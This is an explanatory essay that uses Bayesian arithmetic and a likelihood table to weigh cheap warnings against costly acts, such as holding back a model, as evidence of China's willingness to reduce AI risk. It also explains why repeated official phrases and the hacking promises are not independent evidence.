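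Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that China would make real sacrifices to reduce AI risk. Out of 1,000 governments in China's position, 300 would then be willing and 700 would not. Suppose also that 90% of the willing governments would issue a general warning about AI, and so would 70% of the unwilling ones, because a warning sounds responsible and commits them to nothing. Then 270 willing and 490 unwilling governments would issue warnings, so an observer who hears one should raise the estimate to 270 out of 760, or a little over 35%.

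A signal that requires a sacrifice, such as holding back a finished flagship model, would separate willing from unwilling governments much better. Suppose 300 of 1,000 governments are willing, and 50% of the willing ones and 10% of the unwilling ones would hold back a model. Then 150 willing and 70 unwilling governments would do so. The chance that a government that holds back a model is willing would be 150 out of 220, or about 68%, up from 30%.

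| What the observer sees | Likely if leaders are willing | Likely if they are not | Estimate moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning | 90% | 70% | about 35% |
| No warning at all | 10% | 30% | about 13% |
| A costly act | 50% | 10% | about 68% |
| No costly act | 50% | 90% | about 19% |
| A costly act that also serves another aim | 50% | 40% | about 35% |

Silence would be stronger evidence about a government's willingness to act than a warning is, because most governments, willing or not, would say something. Not having taken a step that requires sacrifice also counts against willingness, but less than taking one would count in favour, because half of the willing governments have not acted yet either.

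The draft limits on exporting AI models fit the last row, since a government indifferent to catastrophic AI risk might also propose them to protect its industry. Even an expensive measure can be weak evidence that officials fear losing control of AI if it serves another aim.

The example's weak point is the 70%, a guess about how readily an unwilling government would issue a warning. If the true figure were 30%, a single warning would raise the estimate to about 56%. The hacking case is a reason to keep the guess high. Segal and Laskai suspect that Beijing never meant to stop. If they are right, an unwilling government made an explicit promise, negotiated at a high level, with its president speaking in public.

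### Why ten speeches are not ten pieces of evidence

If every warning counted as separate evidence, ten warnings, each with the same 90% and 70% probabilities, would raise the estimate from 30% to about 84%, much more than the costly act would. This calculation assumes that each speaker decides independently whether to warn, as if the warnings came from ten different governments.

Once Xi has used a phrase, Chinese officials below him repeat it whether or not the leadership would make sacrifices to act on it. Someone who had heard his April 2025 formula about monitoring, early warning and emergency response could have predicted most of its later uses without knowing anything about the leaders' willingness to act.

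If willing and unwilling governments are equally likely to repeat a formula, nine repetitions leave the estimate at a little over 35%. If willing governments repeat it on 95% of occasions and unwilling ones on 93%, nine repetitions would raise the estimate only to about 40%.

China also repeated its promise about commercial hacking, making similar commitments to Britain, Australia, Canada and the G20 after its agreement with Obama. Whatever made Beijing willing or unwilling to keep the first promise applied to the others too, so anyone who counted them as five independent assurances would have been much too confident by 2018.

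A later statement can still be informative if it departs from the standard wording or reaches a different audience. Xi's closed-door mention in January 2026 of technology going out of control did both, so it deserves more weight than another official quoting the Shanghai speech.
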